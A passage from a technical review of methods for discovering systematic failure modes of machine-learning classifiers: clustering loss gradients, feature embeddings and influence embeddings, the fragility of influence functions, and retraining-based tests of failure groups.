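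The loss is a proxy for the length of the gradient, but the two scale differently. In a two-class model |p − y| = 1 − e^(−L), so a loss of 3 gives an error factor of 0.95 and a loss of 6 gives 0.998. The second example counts twice as much in the Spotlight's objective, but its gradient is only about 5% longer for features of the same length. Some very confident errors are mislabelled examples, so the search could select a badly labelled region of the data.

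Eyuboglu and colleagues object that the loss can't distinguish false positives from false negatives. d'Eon and colleagues consider it an advantage that the Spotlight, unlike GEORGE, can group examples from different classes. They ran it on a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces, and the first region it found consisted of faces in profile. If the model mistakes women in profile for men and men in profile for women, the Spotlight can return all of these errors together. The last-layer gradients for the two kinds of error would point in opposite directions and probably form two clusters, although the cause is the same and an engineer might fix both with more profile photographs.

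Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a direction instead of a region. For each class they train a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points with as wide a margin as possible. Its inputs are CLIP embeddings x_i, and its target c_i is +1 if the model classified the example correctly and −1 if it didn't. Training minimises

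½‖w‖² + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − c_i(w·x_i + b)).

The vector w is the failure direction, and the examples with the most negative values of w·x + b are the most typical failures. After training, w is a weighted sum of the embeddings of correct answers minus a weighted sum of the embeddings of errors. Averaging the gradients of one class also weights the feature vectors by error, but in proportion to p − y. The support vector machine is trained only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't use the model's confidence or the predicted class.

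The classifier's accuracy at predicting errors on held-out data measures how consistent the failure is. Jain and colleagues trained models to tell old faces from young ones on photographs in which most of the old people were men and most of the young were women. The stronger they made this bias, the more accurately the classifier predicted the errors. However, one direction per class can't represent several failure modes. If a model fails on very dark and overexposed photographs but not on those in between, no single flat boundary separates the errors from the correct answers.

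### What features offer

A feature vector needs only one forward pass and, unlike a loss gradient, no label. *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2023) uses this when labels are expensive, as in medicine. It links examples whose features are close and defines a failure pattern as a connected set of at least M misclassified examples. The algorithm starts with no labels. In each round, annotators label a small batch of examples, chosen partly for variety and partly for being close to examples already found to be misclassified.

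Features can also come from an outside encoder. Domino uses CLIP, so it can analyse a model that is available only through an interface. Because CLIP embeds text as well as images, Domino can pick a phrase to describe each slice. This naming step needs only the embeddings of a group's members, so it could label groups found by clustering gradients too.

The choice of encoder is not obvious, though. Jain and colleagues avoid the failing model's own features because a model that fits its training data perfectly may have memorised rare cases. The few older women in the training set can then have features quite unlike those of older women in new photographs. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on photographs, outside encoders did better than the classifier's own activations, but by much less when the model relied on a misleading cue. They reason that such a model probably represents the cue in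 its activations. Sohoni and colleagues got much better results from an outside encoder on celebrity photographs, but worse results on their three other data sets. The silhouette score would have misled them, because it was low for the encoder that worked so well on the celebrity photographs. General encoders also do poorly on specialised images, so Eyuboglu and colleagues had to train their own for chest x-rays, on 89,651 pairs of images and reports.

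Finally, features preserve differences among correctly classified examples that loss gradients shrink. In skin photographs used by Sohoni and colleagues, some benign lesions appear next to a brightly coloured patch. Benign lesions far outnumber malignant ones, and a standard model classified essentially all of them correctly, so there were no benign errors to cluster. But benign lesions without a patch are harder to tell from cancer, which matters once a clinic lowers the threshold to catch more cancers. GEORGE put photographs with and without a patch into different clusters more than 99% of the time. It often also separated the patches by colour, a distinction that an analyst would have to recognise as irrelevant.

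### How well distance tracks shared attributes

All of these methods assume that examples with similar features have something relevant in common. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption for CLIP features by measuring the distance between pairs of images that share at least a given number of attributes. They used CelebA, which has 40 yes-or-no attributes for each celebrity photograph, and CUB-200, which has 312 for each bird photograph.

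| Collection | Shared attributes | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Chance of being farther apart than a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0 or more | 9.49 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| CelebA | 5 or more | 8.89 | 1.21 | 0.34 |
| CelebA | 7 or more | 8.32 | 1.80 | 0.25 |
| CUB-200 | 0 or more | 7.37 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| CUB-200 | 15 or more | 6.29 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| CUB-200 | 24 or more | 3.42 | 3.18 | 0.12 |

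Images that share attributes tend to be closer together, but not reliably. Two celebrity photographs with at least five attributes in common have a one-in-three chance of being farther apart than two photographs picked at random. The standard deviation in the last row is nearly as large as the mean, which would happen if many of the pairs were almost the same picture and the rest were about as far apart as random pairs.

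Rezaei and colleagues also looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of randomly chosen images. In CelebA, an average of 3.56 attributes appeared in at least 70% of the neighbours. When they searched by attribute instead, they found 50 images that shared an average of 7.55 attributes with the starting image. For birds, the figures were 2.53 and 12.34. The attribute search has an advantage because it can pick whichever attributes suit each image.

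They conclude that clusters in feature space will inevitably contain irrelevant images. The worry is reasonable, but the test counts all attributes equally, and a failure mode usually depends on only a few. The images in a cluster could share the one attribute that confuses the model and differ in most others. The test also gives no reason to prefer gradients. If a classifier's own features have the same weakness, its last-layer gradients inherit it, since h · h′ is one of the two factors in the dot product of two gradients.

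PRIME groups images by tags instead of distances. A pretrained tagging model lists what each image contains, and the method checks combinations of up to four tags. A combination counts as a failure mode if accuracy on the images that have all its tags is much lower than on the class as a whole, and if dropping any one tag raises accuracy. One classifier got 86% of ape photographs right but only 42% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". The tags describe every group, but PRIME can't find a failure that the tagger has no tag for. In a check on 100 butterfly photographs, the tagger found 82% of the tags that applied.

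### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have moved further towards tags and named concepts. *FailureAtlas* (2025) attributes the poor coherence of earlier slices to entangled representations, in which one direction in feature space mixes several attributes. It studies models that generate images from text and actively explores combinations of concepts, so it doesn't depend on a fixed test set. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, 2025) studies models that locate objects in a scene, where a failure may depend on how objects relate to each other. It forms explicit hypotheses about such patterns and tests them statistically. Konforti and colleagues work with networks that first predict named concepts and then derive the class from them. They can therefore separate slices where the model got a concept wrong from slices where it got every concept right but the combination was rare, a difference that clustering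 ordinary features doesn't show directly.

Other methods still use embeddings. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on retesting systems built on language models, describes two, EDisa and LADDER. EDisa reduces the dimension of its vectors with principal component analysis and fits a Gaussian mixture that accounts for the size of the error. LADDER maps the classifier's own features into a shared image-text space and, for each class, takes the difference between the average features of correctly and incorrectly classified images. This difference is similar to, but simpler than, Jain and colleagues' failure direction. LADDER then retrieves sentences that match the difference and treats the images that lack the attributes in those sentences as candidate slices. None of these recent methods clusters loss gradients.

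Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, apply Domino's mixture to chest x-rays. They join embeddings of the image, the radiologist's report and the scan's technical data. In one trial run with noisy labels, they clustered only the misclassified images of each class, using embeddings without labels or predictions. Precision more than doubled for every type of embedding except technical data alone. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, but it is consistent with the algebra of the last layer. Liu and colleagues treat each diagnosis as a yes-or-no question, so sorting the errors by class already captures what the labels and predicted classes could add.

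## Turning raw gradients into vectors that can be clustered

Loss gradients need more preparation than feature embeddings before clustering, because a gradient's length depends on more than the cause of the error and standard software doesn't keep a separate gradient for each example. Henn et al., Zeng et al. and Wang et al. all clustered gradients but prepared them quite differently, and each choice can change which errors fall in the same cluster.

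### One gradient per example

Training needs only the average gradient over a batch, so the software adds up the examples' gradients during the backward pass without storing them separately. The simplest way to get separate gradients is to run the examples one at a time. This is slow per example, but a backward pass takes only about twice as much compute as a forward pass, and a few thousand errors are manageable. For a dense layer, each example's gradient is b aᵀ, so the analyst can instead record the backpropagated signals b and the incoming activations a for a whole batch and multiply each example's pair afterwards. The model should be in evaluation mode, because in training mode dropout switches off units at random and batch normalisation makes each example's gradient depend on the rest of the batch.

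The loss also has to measure a single error. A network that detects catheters in ultrasound images can find one catheter and miss another in the same image, and the gradient of the image's total loss would mix the two. Henn and colleagues therefore used the loss for each individual object.

A gradient's length depends on which layers the analyst includes. Wang and colleagues used the 8.9 million parameters in the final layer of a ResNet-18 and the block before it. At four bytes per number, one such gradient takes 35.6 megabytes, and the gradients for 5,000 photographs take 178 gigabytes. The 512-number feature embeddings of the same photographs would take about 10 megabytes. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the full gradient of a single example takes 32 gigabytes, which is one reason to use the much shorter gradients of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added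 matrices.

Zeng and colleagues used every parameter of their small models, but for BERT they used only the last transformer layer and the prediction layer. Memory limits explain such choices more than theory does. Capturing more than the features and the residual requires including earlier layers, which makes the vectors longer and takes more memory.

### Shortening

The analyst can shorten each gradient right after computing it and then discard the original. Random projection multiplies the gradient by a matrix R with k rows, whose entries are independent normal random numbers with variance 1/k. The result, Rg, has k entries and on average the same squared length as g. If two gradients of length one have cosine c, the dot product of their projections is typically off by

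√((1 + c²)/k).

With k = 100 and c = 0 this is 0.1, and with k = 1,000 it is about 0.03. The error depends on how many dimensions remain, not on the original number. For 8.9 million parameters and k = 100, R has 890 million entries, which take up 3.6 gigabytes unless the program regenerates them from a random seed as needed.

*Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) compares several alternatives, including principal component analysis, a fast structured form of random projection, and LOGRA. LOGRA uses the product structure of a dense layer's gradient, shortening b with one small matrix and a with another. For ResNet-18's last layer, which has 1,000 outputs and 512 inputs, shortening b and a to 10 numbers each gives a vector of 100 entries. The two matrices have 15,120 entries in total, compared with 51.2 million for an ordinary projection of the whole gradient.

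Henn and colleagues averaged the features over all positions in the image, then shortened the features and gradients in the same way. The averaging makes the comparison fairer, because the gradient of a convolutional filter is already a sum over positions.

With few errors, the analyst can skip the shortening step. Zeng and colleagues gave DBSCAN a table of distances between every pair of examples in a class. For 475 errors, the table has about 226,000 entries. For dense layers, the analyst can compute each entry from the signals and activations without writing out a gradient. But the table grows with the square of the number of examples, taking 100 megabytes at 5,000 examples and 40 gigabytes at 100,000.

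### Size of error and kind of error

Most clustering algorithms use Euclidean distance by default. For two gradients it splits into two parts:

‖g − g′‖² = (‖g‖ − ‖g′‖)² + 2‖g‖‖g′‖(1 − cos(g, g′)).

The first part depends only on the lengths. The second depends on the angle, which reflects whether the errors need the same kind of correction, but it also scales with both lengths. Suppose one gradient has length 1, a second has length 3 and points in the same direction, and a third has length 1 and is at right angles to the first. The first gradient is 2 away from the second but only 1.41 away from the third, so k-means would sooner group it with the third, even though the second needs a larger correction of the same kind and the third needs an unrelated one.

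The residual's length varies by at most a factor of two among errors. Larger differences in gradient length come from the lengths of the feature vectors or, in earlier layers, from the activations and backpropagated signals. These differences can reflect an image's brightness or a text's length as easily as anything about the failure.

Dividing every gradient by its length makes the squared distance between two gradients 2(1 − cos), which depends only on the angle between them. If the data include correct answers, this also makes their smaller gradients as long as the others. But it can favour odd examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) looked for the training sentences behind a language model's factual answers, and scaled gradients to length one so that a few very long ones wouldn't dominate. Of the sentences ranked in the top ten, 22% were fragments without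 a finite verb, such as a dateline with a city and a date. The researchers attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text.

With m as the class mean, the centred cosine distance of Zeng and colleagues is

d(i, j) = 1 − (g_i − m)·(g_j − m) / (‖g_i − m‖ ‖g_j − m‖).

The formula in their paper squares both lengths in the denominator, apparently a misprint, since the result would not be a cosine. They recommend centred cosine distance for its results on bird photographs, but its advantage there was small. DBSCAN on gradients had an adjusted Rand index of 0.75 with centred cosine distance and 0.73 with Euclidean distance, where 1 is a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 is chance. On their synthetic data, Euclidean distance did better, scoring 0.77 against 0.69. These tests include examples the model got right, which help Euclidean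 distance, so the case for cosine distance is stronger when only errors are clustered.

### The number of clusters

| Step | Henn and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Errors only | All training examples, one class at a time | All held-out examples |
| Shortening | Random projection, then UMAP to 10 dimensions | None | Influence embeddings with 100 dimensions |
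| Distance | Euclidean, on UMAP's output | Cosine, after subtracting the class mean | Euclidean, with cluster centres scaled to length one |
| Algorithm | K-means | DBSCAN | K-means |
| Number of clusters | 3 to 10, by silhouette score | Follows from DBSCAN's two settings, chosen by silhouette score | Set by the user, or found by a recursive rule |

Henn and colleagues found eight groups for the tissue slides and six for the ultrasound images, so their upper limit of ten did not restrict the number of groups. A model with more failure modes would need a higher limit. For each class, Zeng and colleagues tried five radii and six values for the minimum number of neighbours, from 10 to 100. DBSCAN with a minimum of 10 can't return a group of six errors, however similar they are, so anyone looking for rare failures would need a lower minimum. When Zeng and colleagues varied both settings more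 finely on the bird photographs, the match with the true groups stayed fairly stable.

Wang and colleagues point out that users rarely know how many clusters to ask for, but often know what would count as a problem. Their method, InfEmbed, therefore has a second version, InfEmbed-Rule, for which the user sets a maximum accuracy A, a minimum size S and a branching factor B. The procedure starts with the whole data set and does one of three things:

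- If the set has at least S examples and an accuracy of at most A, it returns the set as a slice.
- If the set has fewer than S examples, it drops the set.
- Otherwise it splits the set into B clusters with k-means and repeats the procedure on each.

On ImageNet, with A = 40%, S = 25 and B = 3, this produced 25 slices containing 954 photographs, with an overall accuracy of 34.9%. Splitting into two clusters at each step instead of three made no qualitative difference.

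The slices are only a little below the 40% limit, as expected from a procedure that stops as soon as a set qualifies. A returned slice can therefore still contain two failure modes and many correct answers. The 25 slices contain about 620 errors, but it is unclear what share of all errors that is. Wang and colleagues report a test set of 5,000, so at 69% accuracy the share would be about 40%. However, ImageNet's standard validation set has 50,000 photographs, and if they used all of it, the share is about 4%.

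This stopping rule doesn't work on a list that contains only errors. The list's accuracy is zero, so the procedure returns it whole at the first step. An analyst who has only errors needs a different rule, such as stopping when the angles within a cluster are small enough.

### From gradients to influence embeddings

Random projection treats all directions alike. Wang and colleagues instead define two errors as having the same cause if the training data influenced both in the same way, and they choose the directions from that definition. They measure this influence with influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that estimates how the loss on a test example would change if one training example were removed.

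Suppose that training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over n training examples, J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z_i; θ). Removing an example z′ is the same as lowering its weight by 1/n. If its weight falls by ε, the new optimum θ(ε) minimises J(θ) − εL(z′; θ), and the gradient there is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε∇L(z′; θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ/dε − g′ = 0, so dθ/dε = H⁻¹g′.

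Here g′ is the loss gradient of z′, and H is the Hessian of J, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Removal means ε = 1/n, so the parameters move by about H⁻¹g′/n. The loss on a test example z with gradient g then changes by about gᵀH⁻¹g′/n. Without the constant 1/n, the influence of z′ on z is

I(z′, z) = g′ᵀH⁻¹g.

If the score is positive, removing z′ would raise the loss on z, so z′ helps; if it is negative, z′ harms. The score differs from the plain dot product of the two gradients only in including H⁻¹, which accounts for the loss's curvature. For the same gradient, removing an example moves the parameters much further in a flat direction than in a steeply curved one, where the other training examples hold them in place.

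For 8.9 million parameters, H has about 79 trillion entries and would fill 317 terabytes. But multiplying H by a vector doesn't require writing H down, and costs about as much as a few gradient computations. The Arnoldi iteration uses this. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, removes the part that lies along earlier vectors, rescales the rest to length one, and repeats. After P rounds it has P perpendicular directions and a small P × P matrix that describes how H acts on them. An eigendecomposition of the small matrix then gives D directions, the columns of a matrix M, and the curvature along each, on the diagonal of a matrix Λ. The approximation is

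H⁻¹ ≈ M Λ⁻¹ Mᵀ.

Wang and colleagues use P = 500 and D = 100, and estimate H from part of the training data. The 500 directions alone take 17.8 gigabytes for the ResNet-18 layers, so this step dominates both memory and running time. The clustering afterwards is nearly instantaneous. The influence embedding of an example is

μ(z) = Λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ g,

the component of its gradient along each of the 100 directions, divided by the square root of the curvature. Multiplying two embeddings gives back the approximate influence:

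μ(z′) · μ(z) = g′ᵀ M Λ^(−1/2) Λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ g = g′ᵀ M Λ⁻¹ Mᵀ g.

Finally, let E(z) be the list of influences that all N training examples have on z. Wang and colleagues call it the influence explanation. Two errors have the same cause, on their definition, if these lists are similar. The lists are as long as the training set, but a short proof connects them to the embeddings. The difference between two lists, squared and added up, is

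‖E(z₁) − E(z₂)‖² = Σ_n [μ(z′_n) · (μ(z₁) − μ(z₂))]² ≤ C ‖μ(z₁) − μ(z₂)‖²,

with C = Σ_n ‖μ(z′_n)‖². The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz: a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. Since C doesn't depend on the test examples, errors with close embeddings have similar influence explanations.

### Weak points in the derivation

The lemma shows that errors with close embeddings have similar explanations, but errors with distant embeddings can have similar explanations too. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and of 101 training examples, 100 have the embedding (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). Three errors have the embeddings (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 0). The first error's embedding is at a distance of 2 from the second's and 1 from the third's. But its influence explanation differs from the second's by 2 and from the third's by 10. K-means on the embeddings would favor grouping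 the first error with the third, even though its explanation is closer to the second's.

This is easy to fix by multiplying every embedding by the square root of S, the sum of μ(z′_n) μ(z′_n)ᵀ over the training examples. Distances between embeddings then exactly equal the distances between explanations. S has only 100 rows and columns, but the fix requires computing one extra gradient for each training example, or for each example in a sample. The fix is unnecessary if H equals the average of g′g′ᵀ over the training data, because S is then N times the identity matrix. The two are roughly equal for a well-calibrated classifier but can be very different for a network that has fitted its training set almost perfectly.

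The approximation of H⁻¹ also has a weakness, because the method keeps the directions with the largest curvature, which have the smallest weight in H⁻¹. If the curvatures are 100, 1 and 0.01, the weights in the inverse are 0.01, 1 and 100, so keeping the first two directions drops the one with the largest weight. This is harmless only if the gradients have almost no component in the low-curvature directions. The embeddings are therefore best understood as describing influence through the 100 directions with the largest curvature.

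Wang and colleagues also argue that k-means will group examples whose gradients have a large dot product, because Euclidean distance equals the negative dot product plus a constant. The exact relation is

‖μ − μ′‖² = ‖μ‖² + ‖μ′‖² − 2 μ · μ′,

and the first two terms are constant only if all embeddings have the same length, which they don't. A detail of their algorithm largely rescues the argument. In each round of k-means they rescale the cluster centres to length one, which they found helpful, perhaps because it weakens outliers. When the algorithm compares one embedding with several such centres, ‖μ‖² is the same for all of them and so is the centre's own length. The embedding therefore joins the centre with which it forms the smallest angle, whatever its length. Long embeddings still count for more when the algorithm computes the next centres. But the bound in the lemma concerns ordinary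 k-means, so the version that runs is not quite the version that the proof supports.

### Opponents

A cluster of errors doesn't explain itself, and influence embeddings offer a way to trace it back to the training data. Wang and colleagues add up the embeddings of all examples in a slice,

v = Σ_i μ(z_i),

and compute v · μ(z′) for each training example z′. This estimates the influence of z′ on the total loss of the slice. The examples with the most negative values are the slice's opponents, the ones whose removal should help the slice most.

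In one ImageNet slice, most photographs showed sidewinders, a kind of rattlesnake, which the model often misclassified as horned vipers. The strongest opponents were photographs of horned vipers that the model had trouble classifying. As with the two chip-maker stories, the inputs are similar but the confusions run in opposite directions, so the last-layer gradients have a strongly negative dot product. Another slice mixed vine snakes with analog clocks. Its opponents all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake, and this resemblance explains the pairing. For both slices, the search for opponents used the test photographs as a stand-in for the training set, so the model had not been trained on these opponents.

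The residual also limits the method, because a training example that the model fits perfectly has a gradient near zero and can't be a strong opponent, even if it helped teach the model a false rule. If thousands of training stories taught BERT that country names mean "world", and it now classifies all of them correctly, they may rank below a handful of mislabelled stories with large gradients. Scaling the training embeddings to length one would reduce this bias, but could make fragments like the datelines rank higher.

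In a test with bone-age x-rays, Wang and colleagues added an artificial mark to every training image of one age group, so that the model failed on unmarked test images of that group. About 80% of the resulting slice's opponents were training images with the mark. This is encouraging, but because every training image of that age group had the mark, the result can't separate the effect of the mark from that of the class. The result is also unexpected under the last-layer formula, where examples with the same label have residuals with matching signs and so should help each other unless their features point in opposing directions. The harm must come from the earlier layers or from the curvature correction. Even with a good list of opponents, the user has to work out which feature they share.

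### Do influence estimates predict retraining?

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Deep networks usually satisfy neither condition. The direct check is to remove a training example, retrain, and compare the actual change in test loss with the estimate.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran this check on networks of increasing size. On a tiny network for which they could compute the exact Hessian, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. For larger networks they picked the test image with the highest loss and one with median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images in turn. These are the rank correlations for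 networks with weight decay:

| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | CIFAR-10 photographs, highest loss | CIFAR-10 photographs, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

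The estimates get worse as the networks get deeper. They are mostly better for the image with the highest loss, which is useful for studying errors. But each number comes from one test image and 40 removals, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and two test images, the correlations were below 0.15.

The check itself is part of the problem. Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more epochs without removing anything, and the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.68. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph among 1.2 million. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined the metrics and procedures researchers use for this validation because the reason for the fragility remained unclear.

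Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts. First, retraining starts from random parameters, while the estimate describes a small move from the trained ones. Second, researchers add a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, which holds the parameters near their old values. Third, most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also changes the parameters by training them further. The last two parts are the errors from the linear approximation and from solving for H⁻¹g. In their experiments, the first three parts were by far the largest.

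They conclude that the estimates answer a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It asks for the parameters that minimise

(1/N) Σ_i D(f(θ, x_i), f(θˢ, x_i)) − ε L(z′; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the trained parameters and D measures how far the prediction for a training example has moved from the trained model's prediction. In words, the model should do worse on z′ while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. For a plain multilayer network on digits, the rank correlation between influence estimates and actual effects was 0.01 for retraining from scratch, 0.35 for retraining from the trained parameters, and 0.99 for the PBRF. For ResNet-20 the figures were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76.

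Later work has largely adopted this view. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats its estimates as approximations of the PBRF, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a classical response to the poor results of the original form. The PBRF is a sensible target for failure analysis, even if a sceptic could object that almost any method looks accurate when its target is redefined as the thing it computes. An engineer who repairs a model by fine-tuning also starts from the trained parameters and wants to leave other predictions alone. The reassurance from Bae and colleagues' work doesn't fully apply to InfEmbed, though. They used a damped substitute for the Hessian that can't have negative curvature, whereas InfEmbed uses 100 directions of the ordinary Hessian.

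Randomness in training also makes the original target unstable. Two runs on identical data give different models, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the whole distribution of possible models shifts when an example is missing. It proves that influence functions approximate this shift under certain assumptions, without requiring a convex loss. Measuring such shifts requires many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 runs of GPT2-small to measure the effect of removing just 50 examples, because it repeated everything with 50 random seeds. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), averaging estimates over several trained models can help with the mismatch in starting points. Averaging is less useful to an analyst who wants to explain the errors of one model.

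Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fixed all the randomness in training and predicted how one specific model would have turned out with different data. They differentiated through the entire training run instead of using the Hessian at the end. To test the predictions, they removed random 1% subsets of the data and retrained. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, while existing methods reached only 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. A linear estimate can therefore work very well in deep networks, and the weakness is in using only the final parameters, as influence embeddings also do. The exact method is hard to use for clustering because an analyst may have hundreds of errors, and Sindlinger and colleagues consider its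 scalability to many test examples limited.

Researchers usually justify improvements in this field by agreement with retraining, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) observes, but this agreement doesn't show whether the influential examples are related to the behaviour in question. To test this directly, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked whether influence estimates identified the removed sentences. They ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect one. With the best method, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern for phrases like "there are few", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns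 such as "himself", and at most 35% contained both parts of a fact. A plain keyword search scored 100% on the pronouns. Many of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the pattern or full fact were indirectly relevant, for example because they mentioned one of the two names in the fact.

The same experiment gives some support for correcting gradients by curvature, because the method that compared gradients without a Hessian was consistently the weakest of the three. But the task was to find training sentences, and the models were far smaller than current ones, so the result is only indirect evidence that influence embeddings would form better failure groups than raw gradients.

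Identifying opponents depends more on the accuracy of these influence estimates than clustering does. A cluster can be useful even if the influence values are wrong, as long as errors with the same cause get similar vectors. A list of opponents is a claim about particular training examples. An engineer can test it by removing those examples, retraining with several random seeds, and checking whether the slice improves more than it does after removing the same number of random examples from the same classes.

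## Tests that repair each failure group

Henn and colleagues tested each failure group by retraining the model on some of the group's errors and checking whether this also corrected the rest. They used this test to compare gradient clusters with feature clusters, and theirs is the most direct comparison that uses only misclassified examples.

### Learnability and Independence

The test needs a list of failure groups F₁, F₂ and so on, and a set C of examples that the model classified correctly. Henn and colleagues split each of these into a training part and a test part. They fine-tune the original model on the training part of one group F_i, mixed in equal proportions with correct cases, to get a repaired model M_i. With m(M_i, F_j) as the accuracy of M_i on the test part of group F_j, the two scores are

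Learnability(F_i) = m(M_i, F_i),

Independence(F_i) = mean over j ≠ i of [m(M_i, F_i) − m(M_i, F_j)].

The original model got every example in every group wrong, so all these accuracies start from zero. If repairing one group corrects 90% of its unseen members, 20% of a second group and 40% of a third, then Learnability is 0.9 and Independence is the mean of 0.9 − 0.2 and 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.6. The difference between the two scores, 0.3 here, is the average accuracy on the other groups. This spillover is often easier to interpret than Independence.

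The correct cases guard against a trivial repair. If a group contains only missed cancers, a model could fix all of them by calling every image malignant. Henn and colleagues therefore stop the fine-tuning when accuracy on held-out correct cases drops below 0.9, a condition they call Compatibility. They also assume a large set of failures with no wrong labels or corrupted images, an assumption many real lists of errors wouldn't meet.

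### Tissue slides and catheters

The first data set consists of 28-by-28-pixel colour patches from slides of colorectal cancer. The patches show nine types of tissue, two of them malignant, but the model only has to tell malignant from benign. The model is a small network with six convolutional layers, and it classified 91% of the test patches correctly.

The second is a private collection of ultrasound images of catheters inside pig hearts. The model has to find each catheter and estimate its position, and the model's accuracy before repair was only 0.59. Clinicians had sorted the images by eye into known difficult situations, and the data also include the probe's rough location in the body.

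Besides the two kinds of cluster, Henn and colleagues tested random groups, a split into false positives and false negatives, and groups based on tissue type or the clinicians' labels.

| Grouping | Learnability: tissue | Learnability: catheters | Independence: tissue | Independence: catheters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient clusters | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.83 ± 0.12 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.48 ± 0.18 |
| Feature clusters | 0.79 ± 0.25 | 0.83 ± 0.06 | 0.52 ± 0.23 | 0.36 ± 0.07 |
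| Tissue type | 0.92 ± 0.05 | – | 0.58 ± 0.16 | – |
| Clinicians' image type | – | 0.77 ± 0.17 | – | 0.46 ± 0.16 |
| Anatomical location | – | 0.75 ± 0.22 | – | 0.37 ± 0.20 |
| False positives / false negatives | 0.74 ± 0.22 | 0.69 ± 0.14 | 0.74 ± 0.22 | 0.14 ± 0.37 |
| Random | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 0.65 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

On the tissue slides, gradient clusters scored higher than feature clusters on both Learnability and Independence. On the catheter data, the two tied on Learnability, and gradient clusters scored higher on Independence. Gradient clusters also did at least as well as the groups clinicians made by hand, although their Independence score was only 0.02 higher than that of the clinicians' image types.

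Learnability means little on its own. Fine-tuning on a random sample of catheter errors fixed 65% of the unseen ones, so a score of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks. But random groups can't score well on Independence, because each is a sample of the same mixture of errors.

Henn and colleagues don't define the plus-or-minus values, but their repair results include each gradient cluster's score. The eight tissue groups have accuracies of 0.91, 0.93, 0.92, 0.97, 0.99, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.89. Their mean is 0.92 and their standard deviation is 0.04, which match the table. For the six catheter groups, the same calculation gives 0.86 ± 0.12, close to the reported 0.83 ± 0.12. The values therefore almost certainly describe the spread between groups, not how much the scores would vary if the experiment were repeated.

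If we treat the groups as independent samples, the gap of 0.17 in tissue Independence is roughly 1.3 to 2.3 standard errors, depending on the number of feature clusters, which the paper doesn't give. The gap of 0.12 on the catheters is about 1.5 standard errors. Both gaps favour gradients, but neither is large enough to rule out chance.

### Misses and false alarms

Much of the gradients' lead on the tissue slides may come from separating false positives from false negatives (missed cancers). Learnability and Independence are both 0.74 for this split, so the spillover is zero. Fine-tuning on either kind of error fixed none of the other. This is expected from the last layer's algebra, because the two kinds of error have residuals of opposite sign.

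Gradient clustering mostly separated the two kinds of error. Feature clustering may mix them, because a missed cancer and a false alarm can look alike, and a group that contains both needs changes in opposite directions. A few mixed groups would explain why Learnability varies so much among the feature clusters, around a mean of 0.79, but this is a guess because Henn and colleagues don't report what those clusters contained. They also didn't try sorting the errors by label before clustering the features, which would have given feature clustering the same advantage with little extra work.

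A rough calculation suggests that gradient clusters with the same kind of error are less distinct from one another. Three of the eight groups consist mainly of missed cancers, and the other five appear to be false alarms. On average, a group therefore shares its kind of error with about 46% of the other groups. The average spillover is 0.92 − 0.69 = 0.23. If all of it falls on groups of the same kind, repairing one group fixes about half of the errors in each of the others of that kind (0.23 / 0.46 = 0.5).

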